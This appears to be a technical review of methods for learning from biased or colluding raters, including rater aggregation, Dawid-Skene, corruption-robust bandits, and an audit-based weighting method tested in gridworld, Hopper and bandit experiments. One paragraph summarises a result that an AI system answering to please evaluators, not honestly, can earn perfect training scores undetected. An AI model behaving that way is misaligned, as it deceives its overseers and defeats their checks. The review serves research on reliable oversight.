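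| Raters | Score for A | Score for B | In world 0, where A is better | In world 1, where B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Honest | Biased |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Biased | Honest |
| 5 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Biased | Biased |

The two worlds differ only in which raters are honest. Both actions have a mean rating of 0.82 and a median of 1.0. Each rater also gives the same scores with the same noise in both worlds, so grouping the raters or tracking them over time can't distinguish the worlds either. The construction works for any honest share below one half, provided the rival bloc is as large as the honest one and the remaining raters praise everything. The theorem is therefore correct, although its printed proof is wrong.

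The repaired worlds also give a stronger bound. Suppose the learner picks A with probability p in some round. Picking the wrong action loses 0.7, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × 0.7 in world 0 and p × 0.7 in world 1. The average across the two worlds is 0.35, half the reward gap, for any p. The learner may change p as ratings come in, but the ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, so this average holds in every round.

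In at least one world, then, the learner loses an average of ½ × Δ or more per affected round, twice the minimum that Ghasemi and Crowley state. Their derivation reaches one half but unnecessarily divides by two again, so their bound of ¼ × Δ is valid but lower than it could be. If the affected contexts make up 10% of 100,000 rounds, the guaranteed loss in the worse world is 3,500, not 1,750. The bound can't be raised further for these two worlds, because a learner that chooses by coin toss loses an average of exactly 0.35 per affected round in both.

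The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a learner can still succeed by luck. For example, a learner that always picks A loses nothing in world 0, even though it has no evidence that it is in world 0.

### When an honest minority survives

A learner can identify the better action without an honest majority, even though the theorem may seem to require one. In the earlier ten-rater example, two honest raters were enough for the plain average to rank the better action first when the other eight praised everything.

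A more exact condition depends on which groups of raters could be the honest ones. Suppose the learner knows only that at least h raters are honest and that honest raters agree once noise has averaged out. Any group of h or more raters who give the same scores could then be telling the truth. If some action is best according to every such group, the learner can safely choose it, because the honest raters are in one of those groups. Otherwise, the learner cannot guarantee the right choice.

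In the pool with eight praisers and h = 2, the praisers are the largest group, but they rate A and B equally. Choosing A is right if the honest pair are telling the truth and loses nothing if the praisers are. In the repaired proof, raters 3 and 4 could also be the honest pair, and they rate B higher. A learner has no safe choice only when a rival group like this is at least as large as the known number of honest raters and agrees on a different best action.

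The majority-vote theorem is a special case. If at most q of n raters are biased, at least n − q are honest. A rival bloc has at most q members, so when n > 2q it is too small to be mistaken for the honest group.

The condition also requires the biased raters to agree with one another. If eight biased raters each gave a different set of scores, the two honest raters would be the only pair who agreed, and a learner that knew h to be 2 could identify them. Real ratings are noisier, and small groups can agree by chance, so a developer would want to compare raters on many shared questions before trusting two of them over the other eight.

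Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, found the same pattern in simulations. Their method learns from raters who compare pairs of behaviors and gives each rater a trust value that can be positive, near zero or negative. If the value is negative, the learner reverses that rater's preferences. The model's predictions depend only on a rater's trust value multiplied by the difference in reward between the two behaviors. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well.

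One experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a pool of ten. When reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the method chose the right sign for the reward about 99% of the time on average. When the two groups were equal, it did about as well as chance, and when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones, it learned the reverse of the true reward. Random raters had little effect, although large numbers of them could make the result less clear near a tie. Reliable raters therefore did not have to be a majority of the whole pool.

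Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a majority rule, not a guarantee of correctness. The method follows the larger bloc of raters because it starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, which lets that bloc determine the first steps. With three reliable raters and one adversarial one, this start gave the right sign in all 200 runs, while a large random starting reward gave it in only 36%. The raters were the same in both cases, so the ratings alone did not determine the sign, which also depended on the starting point.

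The condition also changes how to read Ghasemi and Crowley's experiment, in which they describe 80% of the raters as adversarial. Two of the ten raters are honest, five give about 1.0 to everything, and three tell the truth in some contexts and reverse the reward in others. Suppose all three reverse it at once and the true rewards are again 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The mean is then 0.71 for A and 0.78 for B, so the learner picks the wrong action, because the three raters who reverse the reward outnumber the two honest ones. If only one rater reversed it and seven gave 1.0 to everything, the pool would still be 80% biased, but A would lead by 0.89 to 0.82.

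Sycophantic raters can form a bloc without coordinating. If a user suggests a false answer, every rater who prefers agreement will favor it. Raters who reward length will likewise all favor the same long answer. A developer estimating the risk should therefore ask how many raters share a bias on the same question, as well as how many are biased at all.

### Information that breaks the tie

Knowing that some ratings are wrong does not, by itself, show which ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for programs that automatically accept or reject a model's answers. For any monitoring method and any accepted answer, some set of true labels is consistent with the records and would make the method misjudge that answer at least half the time. This holds even if the developer knows that the program has accepted some wrong answers. The paper adds that training might still reduce such errors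 without identifying each one.

Auditing the true reward is the most direct way to get the missing information. In the example with 2, 2 and 6 raters, one reliable audit of A would show which bloc is honest. If a random 5% of rounds are audited and 10% of rounds involve disputed contexts, the first useful audit comes after 200 rounds on average. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) had already used a similar symmetry to explain why a manager whose reliable raters are a minority must rate some items personally. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses audits to learn in which contexts to trust each rater.

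A few checked labels can also help correct many unchecked ones under certain conditions. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that, when feedback marks answers as good or bad, its method can recover how often good answers are marked bad and how often bad answers are marked good for each kind of question. The theorem requires these two error rates to sum to less than 1. If 80% of raters reverse the truth on some question, both rates are 0.8 and sum to 1.6, so the theorem does not cover such a hostile majority. It also assumes that the corrected labels converge in distribution to the true ones, which is much of what a developer would want it to prove.

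Another option is to score each answer twice, once as written and once in a standardized version. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) builds two models with identical observed rewards. In one the rewards are genuine, and in the other the presentation of each answer has inflated its reward by a fixed amount. Nobody can distinguish the two models using only one score per answer. The second score can expose the inflation, but only if the bias affects the two versions differently. For example, removing the formatting from a flattering answer would show how much raters like formatting, but not how much they like flattery, because both versions would still contain it.

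A developer can also vary the conditions and see which ratings change. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that observation alone cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. For instance, a user might react strongly to good news because they give it too much weight or because the news really was that good. The paper proposes intervening to tell such explanations apart.

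The paired-answer test is an intervention of this kind. In the example with two rival blocs, the developer could keep the answers fixed and change what the user claims to believe. If raters 3 and 4 change their ratings to match the user's stated belief while raters 1 and 2 do not, the developer has good reason to trust raters 1 and 2 without checking which answer is true. This assumes that the user's belief should not affect an honest rating. The test also cannot detect a bias that stays the same under every condition the developer tries, such as a shared misconception.

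Even perfect feedback may leave open what the trained system has learned. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check answers about those measurements but not about sunshine, which they have not measured. One system might give its honest best guess about sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Both can receive perfect scores throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system. Audits that identify the honest raters would solve the rating problem in this case, but would leave the uncertainty about questions that neither the raters nor the developers can check.

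## Combining ratings when most raters are honest

If honest raters outnumber every group that shares a false answer, ratings alone may be enough to recover the truth. A developer can then choose among several methods, which make different assumptions about the raters who are not honest. Some assume a limit on how many such raters there are. Others assume that the raters' errors are independent or that the total amount of false feedback is small.

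### Means, medians and trimmed means

The simplest rules combine the scores for one action without using any information about the raters. The mean counts every score equally. The median takes the middle score, or the average of the middle two. A trimmed mean discards the k lowest and k highest scores and averages the rest.

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the share of scores that an adversary must control to move the result as far as they like. If the scale has no limits, the adversary needs only one score to do this to the mean, but half the scores to do it to the median. A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest scores can withstand at most k false ones. A bounded scale makes the mean safer than its breakdown point suggests.

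The table shows the results of the rules for three pools of ten raters, with k = 3 for the trimmed mean. Action A is better in each pool.

| Pool | True A, B | Mean A, B | Median A, B | Trimmed mean A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 honest, 3 give A 0 and B 1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.65 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 3 honest, 7 give everything 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.97, 0.76 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 3 honest, 7 give A 0.5 and B 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |

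The median and the trimmed mean give the right result in the first pool, where three saboteurs make the mean give the wrong one. In the second pool they discard the only useful scores and produce a tie, while the mean still ranks A first. (Ghasemi and Crowley also report an experiment in which the median did worse than the mean.) All three rules fail in the last pool.

Even in the first pool, the median works only if the developer removes the noise first. As long as fewer than half of the raters are biased, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, but it may not be near their center. Suppose the honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The three zeros for A pull the median down to the midpoint of the second- and third-lowest honest scores, which is about 0.49 on average. The three ones for B push its median up to about 0.61. A learner that takes the median each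 round and averages the results will therefore choose B. It should instead average each rater's scores for an action over many rounds, then take the median across raters.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives trimming a theoretical basis. In the paper's model, each rater reports "high" or "low" about a question with two possible answers. Honest raters are all equally accurate, while up to k adversaries know the truth, see the other reports and can collude. Guo and Kong compare each rule for combining reports with an ideal rule that uses only the honest reports and is designed with knowledge of how they relate to the truth. If the loss is the absolute error, the trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case shortfall from this ideal, as long as the adversaries' share is below a limit set by the prior odds and the honest raters' accuracy.

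The part of the shortfall due to adversaries is proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of the pool. This factor is 0.125 when γ is 10%, 0.5 at 25% and 4.5 at 45%. The developer also has to know k, and the rule never identifies which raters to distrust, however many questions they answer.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A developer who has many ratings from the same people can estimate how each of them errs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for doing this. They designed it for medical records, where several observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. If raters mark answers as good or bad, the method works as follows.

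1. Guess which answers are good, usually from the raters' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and build an error table for each rater, which records how often the rater approves good answers and how often they approve bad ones. Also estimate the share of answers that are good.
3. Recalculate the odds that each answer is good. Start from the overall odds and multiply by one factor per rater. For a rater who approved the answer, the factor is their approval rate for good answers divided by their approval rate for bad ones. For a rater who rejected it, use the two rejection rates.
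4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that raters make their errors independently. The method also assumes that a rater's error table is the same for every answer.

A rater who praises everything approves 100% of good answers and 100% of bad ones, so their factor is always 1 and their vote changes nothing. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a "spammer" as a rater whose labels do not depend on the truth. The definition is aimed at raters who click at random, but it also covers those who always praise.

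Suppose ten raters judge 1,000 answers, half of them good. Seven raters approve everything. The other three are honest, and each is right 90% of the time. On average, 365 answers get approval from all three honest raters, 135 from exactly two, 135 from exactly one and 365 from none.

If the first guess is a majority vote, every answer starts out labeled good. Step 2 then estimates that 100% of answers are good and has no bad answers to learn from. In step 3, no set of votes can raise the probability that an answer is bad above zero, so the labels never change. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) saves time by starting from a majority vote and keeping only the best guess for each answer on each pass, so it would get stuck here.

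Raykar and Yu instead start with the share of raters who approve each answer. The table shows the resulting probability that an answer is good.

| Honest raters who approve | Answers | Start | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 7 passes | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 365 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 135 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 135 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
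| 0 | 365 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Every answer starts above 0.5, but the seven praisers add the same 0.70 to each, so the differences between answers come only from the honest raters. Those differences are enough for the method to estimate the raters' error tables. It then follows the majority of the three honest raters and labels about 972 out of 1,000 answers correctly.

A common simplification fails here because it replaces each rater's full error table with a single accuracy for good and bad answers alike. From the same start, its first pass estimates the praisers' accuracy at 85% and the honest raters' at 61%. An answer that all three honest raters reject then has estimated odds of more than 46,000 to 1 of being good, and the fit soon rates the praisers as perfect. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*,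 note that an accuracy estimate of exactly 0 or 1 can never change again, and they keep estimates slightly away from both values. That would not correct this fit, because seven raters with an estimated accuracy just below 100% still outweigh three honest ones.

### Seven raters with the same lie

Now suppose that half of the good answers and half of the bad ones are flattering, and that the seven raters approve exactly the flattering ones. From the same start, the first pass of the full method estimates the seven raters' accuracy at 85% and the honest raters' at 61%. By the end, it rates the seven as perfect and the honest raters as no better than chance, so honest votes no longer count. The method assigns complete certainty to its label for every answer, but 500 of those labels are wrong.

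Trying many starting points and keeping the best fit would not help. The method would stay with the truth if it started there, but the false solution makes the observed ratings about 39 times as probable per answer. This is because the model treats errors as independent, so agreement on every answer is extremely unlikely if the seven raters are mistaken but expected if they are all correct.

The result is even worse if the seven reverse the truth every time. The method then estimates that the honest raters are right only 10% of the time and flips their votes to support the wrong answer. Raykar and Yu count this flipping as a strength, since a rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, but it helps only when the method has correctly identified who is wrong.

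Ghasemi and Crowley found that Dawid-Skene collapsed once more than half of the raters were biased, which they attribute to its assumption that the majority is likely to be correct. The two examples suggest a more exact condition. In both, seven of the ten raters are useless, each being right half the time. Both pools still average 62% accuracy, above the 50% that Gao and Zhou require because reversing all the labels would fit the ratings equally well. The praisers do no damage because an error table describes their behavior completely, but such a table doesn't capture that the liars make the same mistakes on the same answers.

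### When a plain vote does better

Gao and Zhou prove that Dawid-Skene can be far more accurate than a majority vote when most raters are guessing. If 100 of 10,000 raters are experts who are always right and the rest toss coins, a majority vote gets about 16% of questions wrong. With far fewer experts, its error rate approaches 50%. Dawid-Skene can identify the experts, and its error rate shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

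Gao and Zhou also describe a pool of raters where majority vote beats Dawid-Skene. Half of the raters are right 80% of the time on common questions and guess on rare ones, while the other half have the opposite skills. Dawid-Skene learns mostly from the common questions, so it gives most of the weight to the first group and then relies on their guesses for the rare questions. Even with a very large pool, there is at least a 30% chance that the number of errors it makes is at least one-eighth of the number of rare questions. A majority vote gives each group enough influence on the questions it answers well. Sycophantic raters whose bias depends on the subject cause the same problem for Dawid-Skene, because a single error table for each rater averages over all subjects.

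Defending against colluding raters requires a different method. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) estimate skill from how often pairs of raters agree. For questions with two answers, a rater's skill is twice their accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If two raters err independently, their rate of agreement, rescaled the same way, is the product of their skills. For example, two raters who are each right 90% of the time each have a skill of 0.8, so their rescaled agreement is 0.64.

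Each pairing therefore implies a value for a rater's skill, given the current estimate for the partner. The algorithm drops the F highest and F lowest implied values before averaging, as a trimmed mean does. It recovers the skills of the normal raters if no rater is compared with more than F corrupt ones and the pairings are dense enough. Ma and Olshevsky still assume that most raters follow the model. They describe an earlier method that works even when colluding raters make up nearly half of the pool, but only if nearly everyone rates nearly everything.

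### Bandits with a corruption budget

Bandit researchers have mostly studied a learner that sees one reward per round and cannot tell who supplied it. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, assume that most rewards are genuine and that an adversary changes some of them, as when bots click on an advertisement. The corruption budget C is the largest change to any action's reward in each round, added up over all rounds. An adversary who changes rewards in 50 rounds, by at most 1 each time, has a budget of at most 50.

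Ordinary algorithms are fragile because they decide early which actions are best. One standard method tries all actions in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. An adversary who corrupts the first few rounds can get the best action dropped, and the learner then loses reward in every later round.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this method at once. The fast copy gets most of the rounds. Slower copies run only occasionally, so each receives a small part of the corruption. If C is 64, a copy that runs in one round out of 64 receives about 1 unit, which it can tolerate. Whenever a slow copy drops an action, the faster ones must drop it too. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

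*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm that never permanently drops an action. It works in increasingly long stages. In each stage, it uses only the previous stage's rewards to judge which actions look worse, and tries those less often. Corrupted rewards in one stage can mislead it in the next, but it still tries every action, so it can correct the mistake later.

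Later work covers linear bandits, in which each action has d numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies a fixed set of actions. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lets the available actions change with the context. Its algorithm gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar cases, where the learner has little other data and one false reward could shift the estimate a lot.

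The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds.

| Work | Effect of corruption on the bound for true regret |
|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Multiplies the usual regret by about KC |
| Gupta and colleagues | Adds about KC |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Adds about d^1.5 × C × log T if C is known, and a further C² if not |
| He and colleagues | Adds about dC if C is known; if not, C must stay below about √T |

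Some regret proportional to C is unavoidable because, as Bogunovic and colleagues explain, an adversary can set every reward to zero for the first C rounds, during which the learner can only guess. They also prove that a learner with nearly the best possible regret on clean data can have regret proportional to T when C is unknown and reaches about √T.

These guarantees suit a short attack, or a week in which some raters misread their instructions. They are weaker when a fixed share of raters is biased. If one rater in a hundred overrates an action by 0.5, its average rating is off by 0.005 in every round. If the learner always chooses that action, C reaches 500 after 100,000 rounds, which is more than √T, at 316. After a million rounds, C is 5,000 and √T is 1,000. He and colleagues show that an error of ε per round gives C = εT, so their regret bound contains a term proportional to T.

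When most raters are hostile, the bound is uninformative. In the earlier example where eight of ten raters gave A 0.5 and B 1.0, the average rating for B was 0.64 too high. Over 100,000 rounds, C is therefore 64,000 and Gupta and colleagues' extra term is a multiple of 128,000, but no learner could lose more than 70,000.

The learner can still succeed when the guarantee is empty. If all raters add 0.1 to everything, C grows just as steadily, but the ranking never changes. The budget measures how much false feedback there is, whether or not it favors a worse action. Researchers still use this measure, for instance in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), which extends the theory to ranked lists of recommendations.

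### Robust preference learning

Recent methods try to make language-model training on comparisons between answers more robust. Ghasemi and Crowley's review groups them by the problem they address. R3M tries to separate outlier preferences from the rest. Two methods from 2025, CNRPO and ZSPO, change the training objective to tolerate mislabeled comparisons or a wrong assumption about how rewards translate into choices. WDPO and KLDPO, also from 2025, are designed for cases where future preferences differ somewhat from those in the training data.

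Ghasemi and Crowley object that such methods could mistake a biased majority view for the truth. The objection is strongest against outlier detection. If eight of ten annotators prefer the flattering answer, the two who prefer the correct one are the outliers, and removing them makes the data look cleaner. Methods that protect against a modest shift in preferences have a similar limit, because the true preferences may lie far outside the range they allow for.

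Methods that track individual annotators can do better, but they still rely on an assumption about honesty. For example, the trust-learning method of Hosseini and colleagues requires reliable annotators to outnumber adversarial ones.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what data the developer has and how the raters are likely to err. With only a few ratings per rater, the developer can learn little about individual raters. A trimmed mean is then reasonable if the main risk is a small group with extreme scores, and the plain mean is better if the main risk is indiscriminate praise. With hundreds of shared questions, Dawid-Skene is worth the extra work if it uses full error tables and starts from vote shares. If raters have different specialties, the developer should fit each subject separately or use a vote instead. Methods that assume a corruption budget suit bursts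 of bad feedback better than lasting bias.

A developer can also estimate rater weights and then pass the weighted ratings to a bandit algorithm. Any error in the weights carries over into what the algorithm learns.

### Signs of a false consensus

A consensus method gives no warning when it converges on a false answer, and its confidence doesn't help detect the mistake, as the flattery example showed. The ratings themselves still contain some signs of it.

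The most useful sign is unexplained agreement among the raters whom the method distrusts. In the flattery example, the method estimates that the three honest raters are guessing, so any two of them should agree on about 50% of the answers, but they agree on 82%. With 1,000 answers, chance cannot plausibly produce that difference, so the raters must have something in common that the fit has missed.

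This check cannot show which group is right. If the method had settled on the true answers, the seven liars would look like guessers who always agree with each other. Honest raters may also agree more than expected, because hard questions can lead them to the same mistakes. But a developer who finds two such groups knows that the ratings have more than one plausible explanation.

Scores that measure how well a rater fits in with the others can rank dishonest raters above honest ones. Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, distrust raters whose labels are hard to predict from everyone else's. In tests on medical and other data, their model lost much accuracy only when a large share of raters consistently reversed the correct label. In the flattery example, though, the liars' labels are perfectly predictable and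 the honest raters' labels are not, so a developer who relied on the score would remove the honest raters.

An estimated share of good answers at or near 0% or 100% suggests that the method is stuck at its starting point, as it was after the majority vote. Rerunning it from several starting points can reveal this. The developer can also refit the method without the whole group of most trusted raters. Leaving out the seven liars reverses the method's classification of about half of the answers. Leaving out only one or two of them would change nothing, because the remaining five or six would still outvote the honest raters.

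## Weighting raters by occasional checks

When ratings fit two conflicting accounts of the truth, an audit can show which one is wrong. Auditing enough actions to train the learner on audits alone is often too expensive, so in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley use audits to judge the raters instead. Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), gives less weight to raters whose scores disagree with the audits and trains the learner on the weighted ratings. A few audits can improve the ratings of unaudited actions, provided that the raters who fail the audits are also the ones who mislead the learner elsewhere.

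### The algorithm

1. Give every rater the same trust weight. With ten raters, each starts at 0.1.
2. In each round, let the learner choose an action and collect a score for it from every rater.
3. With a small probability, the audit rate, check the action. If the audit returns the value z, multiply each rater's weight by exp(−η × |score − z|). The constant η (eta) sets how much a single error costs.
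4. After an audit, divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. In every round, audited or not, average the scores using the current weights and give the result to the learner as its reward.

ESA gives the learner one number per round, as a plain average would, so it can be added to most reinforcement learning algorithms. Ghasemi and Crowley combined it with UCB and with two algorithms for multi-step tasks, Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

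Suppose two honest raters match every audit, eight biased raters miss each by 1, and η is 0.5. The first audit leaves each honest weight at 0.1 and cuts each biased weight to about 0.061. Dividing by the total weight raises these to 0.146 and 0.089, so the biased raters' combined share falls from 80% to 71%. The table continues the calculation at an audit rate of 0.1. Its last column gives the results when the biased raters' error is only 0.2 larger than the honest raters'.

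| Audits | Rounds, on average | Biased share, error gap of 1 | Biased share, error gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 47% | 75% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.6% | 60% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.02% | 35% |
| 50 | 500 | Almost 0 | 2.6% |

The learner may start choosing the better action while the biased raters still hold most of the weight. In the earlier example, the true rewards were 0.9 for action A and 0.2 for action B, but eight raters gave A 0.5 and B 1.0. The learner starts out choosing B, and each audit of B shows that those eight raters are off by 0.8. After two audits, B still has the higher weighted rating, at 0.71 to A's 0.64. After the third, A leads by 0.68 to 0.64, although the biased raters still hold 55% of the weight.

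ESA does not correct earlier ratings, so in the UCB version each action's average still includes the weighted ratings from before the audits. B's inflated average falls because the learner keeps choosing B and now receives lower ratings for it. A's average improves only when the learner tries A again. A developer could avoid this delay by storing every rater's scores and recalculating the averages after each audit.

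### Why the weights converge

Ghasemi and Crowley's proof depends on a condition they call informational dominance, which requires every biased rater's expected error on audits to exceed every honest rater's by at least some margin γ. They track the ratio of the biased raters' total weight to the honest raters' total weight.

1. With eight biased and two honest raters, the ratio starts at 4.
2. An audit shrinks every weight, but it shrinks each biased rater's weight more, by a further factor of at least exp(−ηγ).
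3. Dividing all the weights by the same sum does not change the ratio.
4. After k audits, the ratio is therefore at most 4 × exp(−ηγk). The honest raters' total weight cannot exceed 1, so the biased raters' share is no larger than the ratio.

The printed bound uses t, which counts rounds, where it should count audits, since the weights change only at an audit. At an audit rate of 0.1, the biased raters lose weight ten times more slowly than the formula implies. The number of audits also varies by chance. In 100 rounds there is about a 6% chance of five audits or fewer, which would leave the biased share at 25% or more in the example with an error gap of 1.

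The proof also replaces the raters' actual errors with their averages. This is harmless over many audits, but the bound can fail over a few because an honest rater may be unlucky. If errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that a biased rater has a larger total error than a given honest rater after about 6/γ² audits, which is 150 for a margin γ of 0.2 and 600 for a margin of 0.1. The inequality is conservative, so fewer audits are often enough, but halving the margin can still quadruple the number needed.

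Noise in the audits also makes the margin smaller. Suppose a rater overrates everything by 1, and the audit noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The biased rater's average absolute error against the audits is then 1.79 and a perfectly accurate rater's is 1.60, so the margin is about 0.2. For a bias of 0.5, the margin is only about 0.05.

Multiplying weights also makes small differences between honest raters build up. Suppose two raters are equally honest, their noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the audits are exact. After 500 audits with η at 0.5, their weights could easily differ 17-fold purely by chance. The weighted rating remains unbiased, but it loses some of the benefit of averaging two people's noise. With a hundred honest raters, the loss would be much larger. Reducing η once the biased raters have lost their influence would limit this loss.

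ESA's update rule belongs to an older family of methods for combining expert forecasts. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studied forecasters who learn the true outcome in only some rounds. When the learner checks k of T rounds, the usual worst-case regret, which *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) uses as its baseline, grows like T/√k. With 10,000 checks in 100,000 rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. ESA's exponential bound looks far better because it assumes a fixed margin between honest and biased raters, which the worst-case bound does not.

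A fixed margin also lets a learner check less often. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, studied the prediction of a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. They found that if one expert is strictly better than the rest on average, the number of checks needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100,000 rounds that is roughly 300 checks, whereas ESA with an audit rate of 0.1 makes 10,000. If the raters never change, most of ESA's audits come after the weights have settled.

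### The gridworld with false candy

Ghasemi and Crowley first tested ESA in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. The true reward is +20 for reaching the goal in one corner, −50 for each of four lava squares in the middle, and −0.1 for every step. A square with "candy" is worth no more than any other step, but 80% of the raters score candy at +10 and lava at −1. The audits cover only lava, where they return the true −50. The learner trained with Q-learning for 5,000 episodes, and Ghasemi and Crowley repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

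Learners that used the mean or median rating pursued the candy. The ESA learner detected that most raters had understated the danger of the lava, stopped using their ratings, and recovered the intended behavior.

One audit is enough to remove almost all of the biased raters' influence. They miss by 49, which multiplies their weight by exp(−0.5 × 49) and cuts their share from 80% to less than one ten-billionth. Their share falls this quickly largely because of the scale of the rewards. Even an honest rater who scored lava at −45 would lose 92% of their weight relative to one who scored it at −50. A developer should therefore divide the errors by the range of possible rewards before choosing η.

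The audits never check ratings of the candy, so ESA stops overvaluing it only because the raters who lie about candy also lie about lava. A rater who scores lava correctly and the candy at +10 would pass every audit. The next table shows how the candy's weighted rating depends on the overlap between lying about candy and lying about lava, with eight biased raters who all overrate the candy.

| Biased raters who also lie about lava | Candy rating before audits | Candy rating after lava audits |
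|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 7.98 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 7.98 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 7.98 | 6.63 |
| None | 7.98 | 7.98 |

Two raters who lie only about the candy are enough to keep its rating near 5, and more lava audits would not lower it. The margin in the convergence proof covers errors on audits, so it does not limit errors about anything the audits leave out.

The learner also has to enter the lava before an audit can expose an unreliable rater. With an audit rate of 0.1, it takes ten steps in lava on average to get the first useful audit. This is harmless in a simulation, but where mistakes do real harm, the developer could instead ask the raters to score prepared examples of dangerous actions.

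### The Hopper robot

The second experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop forward. The true reward is its forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a very small penalty for effort. Eight of the ten raters were "lazy" and scored the robot at minus its speed, so the average rating favored standing still. Training lasted 50,000 time steps, with η at 0.05, an audit rate of 0.1 and five random seeds.

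The learner that used the average rating stood still, while the ESA learner reached a speed above 2.0, matching a learner trained on the true reward throughout.

These settings make the lazy raters easy to catch. Their formula leaves out the bonus for staying upright, so their ratings are off by about 1 or more whatever the robot does. If the audits are accurate, the lazy raters would lose their majority after 28 audits, or about 280 time steps. PPO collected 2,048 steps before it first changed the robot's behavior. By then, about 200 audits would have left the lazy raters with almost no weight.

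If the lazy raters had included the bonus, they would have scored standing still correctly, and audits would have exposed them only when the robot moved. Early in training the robot moves at random, so ESA would probably still catch them, but a learner that had already settled on standing still would get no evidence against them from further audits. The same problem can arise in a bandit. Suppose biased raters score a mediocre action honestly and give the best action 0. Only audits of the best action can expose them, and the learner has little reason to choose it. UCB helps because its bonus for seldom-tried actions makes the learner return to them now and then.

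The audits in this experiment may also have revealed far more than a simple check would. Ghasemi and Crowley describe an audit as a spot check on something easy to verify, and in one place say the Hopper audit tests whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort. But their table of settings lists the audit signal as "Latent Reward (Ground Truth)", which is the objective itself. At an audit rate of 0.1, the learner would have received about 5,000 exact values of a reward it was supposed to have no access to. If the table is right, the experiment shows that ESA can identify lazy raters when someone already knows the correct score, but it is weak evidence that ESA can do so using a simple rule about progress.

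### The ten-armed bandit

The third experiment used a bandit with ten actions, ten raters and 5,000 rounds, repeated with 20 random seeds. The audit rate was again 0.1 and η was 0.5. With 80% of the raters biased, true regret grew linearly with time under both the plain average and Dawid-Skene, but sublinearly under ESA. Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the share of biased raters.

| Biased raters | Methods that rely on consensus | ESA |
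|---|---|---|
| 0% | Low regret | Slightly higher regret |
| 20% | Dawid-Skene does as well as possible | Low regret |
| 40% | Occasionally choose a worse action | Low regret |
| 60% and 80% | Regret grows in proportion to time | Sublinear regret |
| 100% | Fail | Fails |

When no raters are biased, ESA does slightly worse than the plain average because it guards against bias that isn't there. Part of the gap may arise because ESA concentrates weight on a few lucky raters, while the plain average uses all ten equally.

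The consensus methods collapse when between 40% and 60% of raters are biased, because the biased raters in this experiment all push the ratings in the same harmful direction and so agree with one another.

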